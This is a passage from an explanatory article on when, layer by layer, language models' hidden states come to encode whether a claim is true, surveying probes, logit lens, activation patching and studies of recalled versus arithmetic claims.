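# When a language model settles whether a claim is true during a forward pass

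## What happens to a claim inside a language model, and how its timing is measured

A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. It turns the passage into lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. In the early 2020s, researchers found that these intermediate numbers tend to differ between true and false statements. A simple classifier can often use them to tell whether a sentence in the input is true, even if the model has output nothing about it. The questions about timing are at which layer this difference appears and at which layer it starts to affect the output.

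The timing matters to developers because it helps them choose which layer a monitor should read. A monitor is a tool that reads a model's internal numbers to flag falsehood, error or deception, and it may detect nothing useful if it reads the wrong layer. Timing can also help researchers understand the mechanism, since looking up a stored fact and working out a sum may take different numbers of steps. Measuring it requires full access to a model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from openly released models with 14 billion parameters (learned numbers) or fewer, which are much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

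### From text to prediction

Before a model processes a sentence, software splits the text into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks. The model starts with one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers.

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out what a layer does. Its attention heads carry information between tokens: at each position, a head takes a weighted sum over the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, with larger weights where two vectors match well by a learned measure. A feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector on its own. One common reading treats this network as a memory, in which patterns in the vector trigger stored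 content. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there:

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + \text{attention}_i^{(\ell)} + \text{feedforward}_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state, the vector for token $i$ after layer $\ell$. The residual stream is the running sum that carries this vector from layer to layer. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that the parts of a standard model communicate only through this stream. They leave open how far that holds for newer designs with several parallel streams.

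After the last layer, the model normalises the final hidden state and multiplies it by a fixed table, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, to get a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. To write a sentence, the model appends one token and runs again, so everything in a single forward pass happens before the model produces the next token.

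### Position and depth

Timing inside a forward pass therefore has two axes, token position in the sentence and depth in the stack of layers. Attention at layer $\ell$ uses the outputs of layer $\ell-1$ only from the same and earlier positions.

The sentence "The city of Paris is in France." is neither true nor false until the word after "in". The hidden states before that word may already contain a good deal of information about Paris, and they may well favour "France", since the model's task is to predict the next token. But the state at "in" is identical in "The city of Paris is in Poland.", so no classifier can use it to tell the two sentences apart. The truth of the claim can show up at "France" at the earliest, and it only makes sense to ask at which layer it shows up from that token onward.

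Most studies read the state one token later, over the full stop. The usual reason is that attention lets the final position gather information from the whole statement (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*). Another reason is that the full stop is the same token every time. Marks and Tegmark (2023) noticed in *The Geometry of Truth* that the state over the last word sometimes mostly reflects the word itself, so statements ending in "China" cluster together whether they are true or false.

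The second example, "(37 + 15) - 4 = 48.", is of a type that Poulis and colleagues use for two-step arithmetic. The model has enough information to compute 52 by the closing bracket and 48 by the equals sign. If it calculates in that order, the state at "4" can use the 52 only in a layer above the one that completed it at the bracket. The model can compare its result with the proposed answer only once that answer appears. Changing the proposed answer from 48 to 51 would leave every hidden state up to and including the equals sign unchanged. A late reading at the full stop is therefore ambiguous, because the comparison itself may take many layers, or it may be quick but have to wait for a result that an earlier position finished late.

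### The linear probe

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's hidden states while leaving the model alone. Poulis and colleagues record the state over the final token after every layer, subtract the training-set average $\mu$, and fit one weight vector $w$ per layer by logistic regression:

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma\left(w^{(\ell)} \cdot (h^{(\ell)} - \mu^{(\ell)})\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

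The vector $w^{(\ell)}$ is the truth direction at that layer. The further a state lies along it, the higher the probability of "true". For simple city claims, the probe is fit on 1,116 statements and tested on 478 others. For two-step sums, it is fit on 700 and tested on 300.

A high test score shows that the layer contains something correlated with truth that a weighted sum can extract. It does not show whether this is truth itself or a feature of the wording that happens to track truth in the dataset, or whether any later layer uses it. A low score is even weaker evidence, because the information may be present at other tokens or in a form that no weighted sum can extract, as Poulis and colleagues concede.

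Logistic regression has a subtler defect, which Marks and Tegmark describe. If another feature varies along a direction that partly overlaps with the truth direction, the fitted $w$ tilts away from that feature's direction. This helps classification, but $w$ no longer points along the direction the model uses. Their cruder alternative is to subtract the average state of the false statements from the average state of the true ones and use the difference as the direction.

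### AUROC, onset and percentage depth

Studies usually score a probe by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. If three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. A value near 0 means the probe separates the statements well but labels them the wrong way round.

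To turn a curve of AUROC values into a date, researchers pick a threshold and take the first layer that beats it. That layer is the onset. The choice of threshold matters more than one might expect. Here are invented scores for two sets of claims in a 32-layer model:

| Layer | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
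| Set B | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

At a threshold of 0.70, set B has its onset at layer 8 and set A at layer 10. At 0.80 the order reverses, with A at layer 10 and B at layer 12. At 0.95, A has its onset at layer 12 and B at layer 20, an eight-layer gap that could be reported as a finding. The scores are the same at every threshold. The order changes because B rises early and slowly while A rises late and steeply, a difference that a single onset layer can't show.

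With 300 test statements, an AUROC of 0.75 has a sampling standard error of nearly 0.03, enough to shift the measured onset by a layer or two where the curve is shallow. The measured onset also depends on which layers are tested. Earlier work often tested only every quarter of the stack, according to *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026). On that grid, with a threshold of 0.90, both invented sets would have their onset at layer 16.

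Models differ in their number of layers, so researchers often convert a layer number into percentage depth by dividing it by the total. Layer 16 is at 50% in a 32-layer Llama model and at 38% in Google's Gemma-2-9b, which has 42 layers. This lets them apply one rule to several models. For example, *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty, takes its readings at two-thirds depth, which is layer 40 of 60 in one model and layer 27 of 40 in another. However, two models may not carry out the same processing at the same percentage depth.

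### The logit lens

A probe needs labelled examples. The logit lens needs none, because it borrows the model's own output step. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, in the blog post *interpreting GPT*. The method takes a hidden state from the middle of the stack and treats it as if it were the last:

$$p^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\left(W_U \, \text{norm}(h^{(\ell)})\right)$$

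The lens gives a probability for every token at every layer. After "The city of Paris is in", for example, one can compare the probabilities of "France" and "Poland" at each layer. To get a verdict on a complete claim, one has to prompt the model for it, for instance by adding "This statement is:", so that "TRUE" and "FALSE" become plausible next tokens. After a bare statement, the next token just starts another sentence, so there is no particular reason for the lens's probabilities to reflect whether the statement is true.

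The formula leaves out everything the remaining layers would have added. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the true output as the same expression with all later updates included, and show that the lens sets the sum of those updates to zero. The lens works tolerably for GPT-2, but in BLOOM and OPT-125M its top token was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. Even where the readout looks sensible, it can favour certain words regardless of context, so "TRUE" may appear to be the model's answer to a claim from the first layers onward only because of that bias.

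The underlying problem, according to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), is that the method treats all layers as sharing one coordinate system, but early layers have not yet rotated their contents into the output's coordinates. Belrose and colleagues correct for this with a tuned lens, which learns a separate translation for each layer. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, uses the average effect that a small change at a given layer has on present and later outputs. Both give cleaner readings from earlier layers. But a lens reading still only describes a state, and *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) warns against treating it as the model's actual next-token distribution or as evidence that the model uses the information.

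### Activation patching

To get evidence that a model uses the information in its hidden states, researchers have to change those states. In activation patching, a researcher copies a hidden state from one run into another and checks whether the output changes. Marks and Tegmark gave models a prompt with two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". A second prompt replaced Chicago with Toronto, which makes the claim true. They copied the hidden states from the Toronto run into the Chicago run one at a time, for each token position and layer.

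Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the usual score. Let $D$ be the logit of "TRUE" minus the logit of "FALSE". The clean run is the one that supplies the states (Toronto), the corrupted run is the one that receives them (Chicago), and

$$R = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

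If the clean run gives +3, the corrupted run −5 and the patched run +1, then R is 6/8, or 0.75, so the patch has recovered three quarters of the difference between the clean and corrupted outputs. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means full recovery.

In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that patching shifted the answer in three places: over the city's name, over the end of the claim and its full stop, and over the last token of the prompt. Only the second is a good candidate for a stored truth value. A patch over the name probably just swaps Toronto for Chicago, so the model processes a different claim. At the last token of the prompt, the output step already turns the state into words like "true".

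Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a state from layer 20 includes whatever the first 19 layers contributed, so a successful patch there shows only that the information arose at layer 20 or earlier. Copying a clean state into a corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient for the answer, while copying a corrupted state into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. Restoring one component has no effect if the output needs two together, and corrupting one has no effect if either is enough. Some models also contain backup components that take over when the usual one fails, which makes the usual one look less important than it is.

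How researchers corrupt the prompt can also change patching results. When Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, adding random noise to the subject produced a clear peak around layer 16. Swapping the subject for a similar one, the method they recommend, produced hardly any peak.

### Four senses of "settled"

These instruments measure different things, so "the layer at which the model settles whether a claim is true" can have at least four meanings.

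A truth value is *readable* at a layer if a probe trained there beats the threshold. It is *stable* from that layer onward if the same probe still works at later layers without retraining. Poulis and colleagues look for stability by comparing the truth directions of all pairs of layers. If the directions point the same way, the encoding has stopped changing. A truth value is *used* at a layer if changing the state there changes the output. The answer is *committed* from the layer after which the model's favoured option no longer changes. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) track this with the logit lens in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*.

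In this invented example, a 32-layer model receives "(37 + 15) - 4 = 51. This statement is:". Probes at the full stop first score above 0.90 at layer 17, and a single probe works at every layer from 21 on. Patching the full stop with a state from the version ending in 48 changes the output at layers 13 to 22, but has little effect at later layers. At the final colon, the lens reading switches between "TRUE" and "FALSE" until layer 27.

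These results are consistent. The patch works before the truth value is readable because at layer 13 it may carry only the number 48, which later layers still have to compare with the sum. It stops working after layer 22 because attention has by then copied the relevant information to later tokens, so changing the original no longer matters. The truth value can be readable before its encoding is stable because a probe fitted afresh at every layer can adapt to each change in the encoding. Commitment occurs at a different token position and also depends on everything else that pushes the model towards one word or the other.

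The most common problem is that information can be readable from a model's hidden states without the model using it. Marks and Tegmark derived two truth directions from the same city claims, one by logistic regression and one by taking the difference of averages, and added each to the hidden states of false claims about Spanish vocabulary. The two kinds of probe classified those claims about equally well. In LLaMA-2-13B, however, the regression direction moved the output only 13% of the way to what a true claim would produce, compared with 77% for the difference of averages. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) makes the general point, for errors in multi-step computation, that reading an internal state successfully doesn't guarantee predicting behaviour successfully.

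### Three labels that are easy to mix up

A probe learns whatever its labels encode, and studies in this area use at least three kinds of labels, which record whether the input statement is true, whether the model's answer is correct, or how confident the model is. For example, given "The city of Paris is in Poland. This statement is:", a model outputs "FALSE" with probability 0.97. The statement is false, the answer is correct, and the confidence is high. If the model had output "TRUE" with the same probability, the answer would be wrong, but the other two labels would not change.

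Two of these labels can coincide by accident in some datasets. If a model answers "TRUE" to every statement, it is correct exactly when the statement is true, so a probe trained to predict its correctness is also trained to predict truth. If the claims are so easy that the model always gets them right, the correctness label never varies and a probe can't learn anything from it. Marks and Tegmark study only the truth of simple factual statements in the input, and explicitly set aside correct question-answering, deception, and cases where a model follows an instruction to answer wrongly.

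Confidence is the hardest of the three to define, because researchers measure it in several ways, by the probability of the output tokens, a percentage the model states when asked, the agreement among repeated answers, or a probe. These measures can disagree. Liang and colleagues give an example from a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, whose sampled answers to a maths question agreed on a wrong result while its hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites earlier work in which the direction that predicts accuracy was nearly at right angles to the one behind stated confidence. Early commitment can't replace these measures, because *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) found it only weakly related to whether the answer was right.

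Probe names add to the confusion. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) trains a probe on whether a model's final answer is correct and calls it a "confidence probe". The name is defensible because the probe outputs an estimated probability of being right, but its best layer cannot be compared with a truth probe's. The truth of a statement cannot be read before the token that completes it, whereas a hidden state over a question may predict whether the model will answer correctly before any answer exists, because some questions are harder than others.

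## The view that recalled facts are judged by the middle layers

According to the first view of timing, a model checks a claim such as "The city of Paris is in Poland." in three steps. At "Paris", the lower layers retrieve what the model has stored about the city, including its country. At "Poland", attention brings together the expected country and the stated one, which don't match. By about the middle layers, the result appears as a shift along the truth direction, usually at the full stop, and later layers only have to read it.

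### Retrieving the fact

Retrieval does seem to finish fairly early. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) looks for the smallest set of layers that an entity's hidden state must pass through before the model can supply a given attribute. These sets end in the early-to-middle layers, after which the attribute needs no further processing. But several different sets, in different regions of the stack, can produce the same fact, and a set can skip layers. Retrieval may therefore be complete by a certain layer without happening at any single layer.

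Probing results are compatible with this view. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), linear probes on the state at a subject's last token recover the subject's attributes much better in the middle and later layers than at the input. But the depth varies between models. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), the block of feed-forward layers most selectively engaged when a model writes facts is layers 12–18 in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but layers 20–26 of 32 in Mistral-7B, which are hard to call middle layers.

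Those studies concern supplying a fact rather than checking one. In *Unveiling LLMs*, Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-2-7B as it judged claims. They summed the hidden states for a claim's nouns and verbs at one layer and inserted the sum into a second prompt in place of the letter "x". The model then wrote out the facts that the vector suggested. For "Empress Matilda moved to Germany as a child", layer 7 produced a birthplace, layer 15 a place of death, and layer 18 the move to Germany, the fact the claim depends on.

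Across claims, relevant facts came mainly from layers 5 to 21. From layer 27 on, over 90% of attempts produced unstructured text. Some of these late failures may be an artefact of the method, which pastes every state into the input layer, where late states fit worst. The model judged only 58% of the general factual claims correctly, so related facts in the middle layers did not guarantee a correct judgement.

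### Marks and Tegmark's evidence for a stored verdict

After retrieving France, the model still has to determine whether the sentence is false. The main early evidence that middle layers also represent whether a statement is true came from Marks and Tegmark in 2023. Other groups had already trained truth probes, but the probes often failed on statements containing "not", and it was unclear what they had learned. Marks and Tegmark therefore used patching to find which hidden states affected the model's output before training probes.

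When they patched hidden states from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, three groups of states shifted the answer: those over the city's name, the end of the claim and the end of the prompt. They hypothesised that the group over the end of the claim stores whether the claim is true. In LLaMA-2-13B, this group extends up to layer 15 of 40.

The smaller LLaMA-2-7B showed the same pattern. LLaMA-2-70B, one of the few larger models in this literature, showed it for city claims but not for translations of Spanish words. So even for one-step facts, a large model does not always collect the result at the full stop.

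*The Geometry of Truth* plots the hidden states at each layer along the two directions in which they vary most. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements overlap in the first layers and separate quickly in the early-middle ones. For statements that join two claims about cities with "and", the true and false ones separate in later layers.

They then tried to change the verdict directly, in the experiment with Spanish vocabulary. They scaled each truth direction so that adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one, as measured by the probe. Then they added it to the middle group of states for false claims and subtracted it for true ones. These are the scores for directions obtained by subtracting averages, where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model calls a false claim true as confidently as it does a real truth, or the reverse:

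| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City claims, plain and negated | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Claims that one number is larger than another | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Nonfactual text with likely or unlikely endings | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The first two rows are impressive because none of the statements behind these directions concerned Spanish, so whatever they capture is not tied to one topic or sentence template. The third row complicates this result, because that direction came from text that was neither true nor false. Among the Spanish claims, truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B gave the text correlated at 0.95, so pushing a state towards "plausible" would also push it towards "true". Marks and Tegmark suggested this explanation but left the question open.

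*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) separates a general truth direction from directions specific to one domain, and adds each at layer 15 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Most of the domain-specific directions made the model more truthful, while the general one made it less truthful. Intervening at this depth therefore affects the output, but a direction that works for probing across many topics may be a poor one for steering.

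### How a comparison could become a direction

These experiments don't explain how matching two words produces a truth direction, or why a model trained only to predict text would develop one. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) answers both questions for a model small enough to analyse completely.

One proposed explanation for why models track truth is the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which holds that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a text contains the false claim that Tokyo is the capital of France, the next claim is more likely to be false, so a model that registers the first error can better predict what follows.

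Each sequence in the toy training data contains a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "France Paris Italy Rome". With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. When there are many possible attributes, distinguishing correct sequences from random ones reduces the model's loss on the last prediction by up to $H_2(\rho)$, the binary entropy of $\rho$. This maximum is one bit if half the sequences are random, but only about 0.08 bits if 1% are.

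The simplest version of the model has a single attention layer that weights all tokens so far equally, and no feed-forward network. Training shapes a matrix $W$, which determines what each token contributes. With the coefficients simplified, it comes to

$$W e_x = -\alpha\, e_x + \beta\, u_{g(x)}, \qquad W e_y = \alpha\, e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta\, u_y$$

Here $e$ stands for an input token, $u$ for a prediction of an output token, and $g(x)$ for the correct attribute of subject $x$. "France" adds a prediction of Paris and subtracts the input token France. "Paris" adds the input token France and subtracts the prediction of Paris. The four terms cancel when the attribute is correct for the subject, and all four remain when it isn't.

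In this worked example, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 2, and averaging over two tokens halves each to 1. The state over the attribute also contains the attribute itself and a fixed marker for its position. Other position terms cancel if their coefficients are equal, so the table leaves them out.

| Claim | France | Japan | Paris | Tokyo | Position marker | Predict Paris | Predict Tokyo | Length of vector |
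|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France Paris (true) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Japan Tokyo (true) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| France Tokyo (false) | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2.45 |
| Japan Paris (false) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2.45 |

No linear probe can separate the true claims from the false ones using these four vectors. The two true rows add up to the same vector as the two false rows, so any weighted sum of the entries has the same average for both classes. The true and false claims differ in the length of their vectors, which a linear probe can't measure.

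Normalisation changes this by dividing each vector by its length, which leaves the position marker at 0.71 for the true claims and 0.41 for the false ones. A probe that reads only this entry, with a threshold of 0.56, now classifies all four claims correctly. The marker has nothing to do with geography, but it was the same in every row before the division, so its value afterwards depends on how much was left over from the comparison.

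The same division makes the truth value useful for prediction. After "France Paris Italy", the vector contains little besides the prediction of Rome, so the division scales that prediction up. After "France Tokyo Italy", the vector also contains an equally strong leftover prediction of Paris. This makes the vector longer, so the division shrinks both predictions. The model becomes less confident in the attribute it recalled, which is appropriate when the second attribute is probably random.

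When Ravfogel and colleagues trained all parts of a one-layer model on 512 subjects with 1% false sequences, it memorised the correct attributes within 1,000 training batches. The truth direction appeared abruptly only after about 7,500 batches, and again it was present only in the normalised activations. In four of five three-layer models, truth first became readable at the first attribute, and the second layer then copied it to the next subject. In this small case, a comparison is followed by a result that persists to the last layer, which is the order the middle-layer view requires.

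### How far the account holds in real models

The evidence that false statements occur together in natural text is weaker than the mathematical argument. In a corpus of 2,913 news articles, annotators had marked 2.1% of events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as chance would predict. But this label marks events that an article presents as not having happened, such as a strike that the unions called off. An accurate article can contain many such events, so the result shows that denials cluster without establishing that false statements do.

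The behavioural predictions have better support. In Llama-3-8B, on claims about which language a person speaks, a linear probe was over 95% accurate in all middle and late layers and peaked around layer 11 of 32. Putting two false sentences before a claim, instead of two true ones, made the correct answer about 4.5 times less probable. Adding the truth direction at layer 11 tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences. This partial reversal is better evidence than the drop alone, which would also appear in a model that simply continues a pattern of wrong answers.

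Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia-6.9B, a larger model with public training checkpoints. Truth became readable gradually, over many layers. They offer the toy model as one possible mechanism, and the Pythia result suggests that larger models use others as well.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) supports the more general idea of a comparison. It uses pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet.", and finds the main direction along which the model's states at the full stop differ between the two. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this direction worked best at layer 16 of 28, with an AUROC of 0.94 on 45 well-known facts. The AUROC was only 0.79 on 250 more obscure claims, and the model correctly completed just 32% of the facts in a sample from the same collection. This would be expected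 if the signal depends on retrieval, because a model that recalls no attribute has nothing to compare the claim with.

Across fourteen models, attention contributed more than the feed-forward networks to the truth signal at its peak. This is also consistent with the model comparing words, although measuring the signal at the full stop biases the result towards attention, since only attention can bring information there from earlier tokens. One layer later, the feed-forward contribution opposed the signal, so the signal formed in the middle layers does not pass through later layers unchanged.

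### Truth neurons

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, looked for the individual neurons involved, defining a neuron as a single number in the activations of an attention or feed-forward part. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, each with one correct and one incorrect option labelled A and B.

To measure a neuron's contribution to an answer, they raised its activation in 20 steps from a baseline to its actual value and added up the effect on the answer's probability:

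$$\text{Attr}(n) = (n - n_0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(n_0 + a(n - n_0)\big)}{\partial n}\, da$$

where $n_0$ is the baseline and $f$ the probability of the option. They calculated this for the correct and the incorrect option and subtracted the second from the first. A neuron qualified if the difference was reliably positive and the neuron was among the most influential in at least 40% of the questions. They used only questions the model got right, and selected neurons on one half of the data before testing them on the other.

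Then they set the chosen neurons to zero in six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The effect was clearest in Llama-3.1-8B, where suppressing 37 neurons cut accuracy from 62% to 43%, while suppressing 37 random neurons left it at 62%. Suppressing the chosen neurons also lowered accuracy on two other question sets by between 7 and 8 percentage points, to 62% on TriviaQA and 54% on MMLU. The effect was weakest in OLMo-2-7B, where suppressing 655 neurons lowered accuracy from 51% to 49%. A small drop is expected there because accuracy was already near chance.

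Most of these neurons lay in the middle layers, with a second cluster later on. The first cluster fits the view well. The second might convert a judgment of truth into a choice of letter, which would parallel Marks and Tegmark's states at the end of the prompt, but the experiment doesn't test this. It measured whether a model picks the correct answer to a question, which differs from whether a statement in the input is true. The 43% figure is also below the 50% that guessing would give, so the intervention may have damaged the model's ability to answer in the required format as well as its preference for the truth.

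### What the view predicts

If this view is right, probes for the truth of recalled claims should start to work by the middle layers, as probes on city facts do, with near-perfect accuracy in early layers. The truth direction should then stay the same, so that a probe trained on a middle layer still works near the end. Changing the hidden state at the full stop should alter the answer if the change is made up to the middle layers, and have less effect in later ones. The signal should be weaker for obscure facts but not appear many layers later.

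"Middle" covers a wide range in practice:

| Measurement | Model | Layers | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate probe, language claims (Ravfogel and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B | 11 of 32 | 34% |
| Last state in the group that stores the clause's truth (Marks and Tegmark) | LLaMA-2-13B | 15 of 40 | 38% |
| Feed-forward layers most engaged in writing facts (*Look Before You Leap*) | Llama-3.1-8B | 12–18 of 32 | 38–56% |
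| Best single truth direction (Vicidomini) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 16 of 28 | 57% |
| Feed-forward layers most engaged in writing facts (*Look Before You Leap*) | Mistral-7B | 20–26 of 32 | 63–81% |

The rows measure different things, so they can't establish a single depth at which models settle whether a claim is true, but most fall between a third and three fifths of the way up the network. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that in Gemma-2-2B, a small model, truthfulness is most strongly represented in the middle layers, while toxicity and sentiment consolidate later, so probes for different properties don't all do best in the middle.

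Evidence on stability is less direct. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, had four models support or refute statements, with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. At each layer they measured the angle between the two resulting truth vectors. The vectors were nearly at right angles in the early layers. The angle was smallest around layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, and between layers 20 and 25 in two smaller models. For most datasets it then stayed roughly constant. In three of the four models it grew again when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training.

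The angle would stay flat across layers if the truth direction had stopped moving, but also if both vectors kept rotating together, because it is measured between two prompts at the same layer and never between layers. Marks and Tegmark compared layers and found that in LLaMA-2-13B, the directions for plain and negated city claims kept shifting relative to each other until they aligned in later layers. The evidence is therefore stronger for early onset in recalled facts than for an unchanging direction.

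Nearly all of this evidence comes from claims that one lookup can settle, such as a city's country, a word's translation or a person's language. The toy model has a single type of fact and one correct attribute per subject. The number comparisons involve only two numbers between 51 and 99. The two-part city claims are the closest thing to a multi-step check, and their true and false versions already separated in later layers. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions are reliable mainly for factual recall and break down when the model has to compute and store intermediate results. The comparison step needs an expected answer, which the model must first calculate for a claim like "(37 + 15) - 4 = 48."

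## The view that inferred claims are judged later than recalled ones

On the second view, a model may well judge a recalled fact by the middle layers, but it needs more layers to judge an inferred claim, because it can only do so after the layers that compute the expected answer.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) suggests how deep those layers are. It trains probes on the hidden state at the equals sign to recover the number a model is about to write. For sums inside longer written solutions, accuracy improves sharply between layers 15 and 20, and the best probes reach about 92% in the top layers. The model would have to work out this number before comparing it with a proposed answer, so the comparison would happen in later layers.

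A late onset can mean that the verdict forms later or that the signal is weaker at every layer. If the verdict forms later, the AUROC curve for inferred claims should resemble the one for recalled claims but start rising in deeper layers. A weaker signal also makes the curve cross the threshold later, as happened with the slowly rising set B in the invented scores above. Both patterns occur in the evidence, but only a shifted curve supports the second view.

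### From one city to three-step sums

Poulis and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They assembled nine sets of true and false statements and ordered them, within each group, by the number of operations that a check requires:

| Task | What the check requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| F1 | One fact and a negation | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
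| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| F3 | Counting in a list of two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| F4 | Counting in a list of five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Rome, Munich, Lyon, Oslo, Dortmund. |
| F5 | Counting for two countries in a list of six cities | As F4, with a second country and number |
| A1 | One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52. |
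| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) - 4 = 48. |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 - 8) = 13. |

All the city tasks draw on the same kind of knowledge, so F5 should not fail merely because its facts are more obscure than F0's. The sums use random whole numbers below 100, and each false answer is off by 1 to 10.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe for F0 is almost perfect from layer 4 of 32, and those for F1, F2 and F3 reach that level in the early to middle layers. The probes for arithmetic and the longer counting tasks become accurate much later. At layer 12, the probe for single sums has an AUROC of only about 0.65.

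F3 seems to require counting but behaves like recall, because a model can check whether both cities in the list are in France, as it would for F2, without keeping a tally. This shortcut fails with longer lists. When Poulis and colleagues added a third city, the probe's performance fell from nearly 1.0 almost to the 0.8 they found for five cities.

Length doesn't explain the results well, although the statements in each group do get longer as they get harder, as Poulis and colleagues acknowledge. Single sums are the shortest statements but become readable late, while F2, which has two full clauses, becomes readable early. In the counting tasks, adding a third city causes most of the drop in the score, and adding a fourth and fifth makes the statements longer without lowering the score much further.

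The distinction between a late signal and a weak one matters more. At layer 25, true and false single sums form separate groups along the truth direction, so their signal is late but strong. Two- and three-step sums still overlap at that layer, and the probe for F4 scores only 0.82. With a threshold of 0.90, F4 might have no onset at all. These harder tasks therefore provide little evidence about delay. An 8-billion-parameter model may be unable to do three-step sums without writing out the steps, and Poulis and colleagues didn't analyse the models' answers.

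Even the comparison between single sums and city facts needs qualification. The layer given for F0 is probably too early, since probes from layers 4 to 10 get negated claims backwards and may be responding to wording. Using the middle layers for recalled facts, where this problem disappears, would leave a smaller gap. The model could also judge most sums by the last digit alone. Among false answers that miss by 1 to 10, only those that miss by exactly 10 have the correct last digit. If all misses are equally likely, checking that digit would catch nine false answers in ten and give an AUROC of 0.95. For addition, subtraction and multiplication, this check needs only the last digits of the two numbers, so a high score on A1 doesn't prove that the model has finished the calculation.

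Recalled claims are readable earlier than inferred ones, and their truth directions are also more stable after the middle layers. When Poulis and colleagues compared truth directions across layers, the early directions for F0 to F3 differed from one another, then changed sharply in the middle layers, and the late ones resembled each other. The directions converged less clearly for arithmetic and the longer counting tasks.

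The same limit on difficult tasks appears in all four models tested, two from the Llama family and two from Gemma. The largest has 9 billion parameters, and none is a reasoning model, the kind trained to write long solutions before answering.

### When disagreement becomes predictable

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on questions instead of claims. Some were factual questions, either about well-known or obscure entities (PopQA) or from a deliberately difficult set (SimpleQA). The others were school word problems (GSM8K) and easy and hard maths problems (MATH).

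Each model answered every question ten times. Ghosh and colleagues grouped answers with the same meaning and calculated their semantic entropy, a measure of disagreement. With $p_k$ as the share of answers in group $k$, entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, while seven answers of "Lyon" and three of "Paris" have an entropy of 0.88 bits. The probe predicts whether a question's entropy is above the median for that model and question set. It reads the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything.

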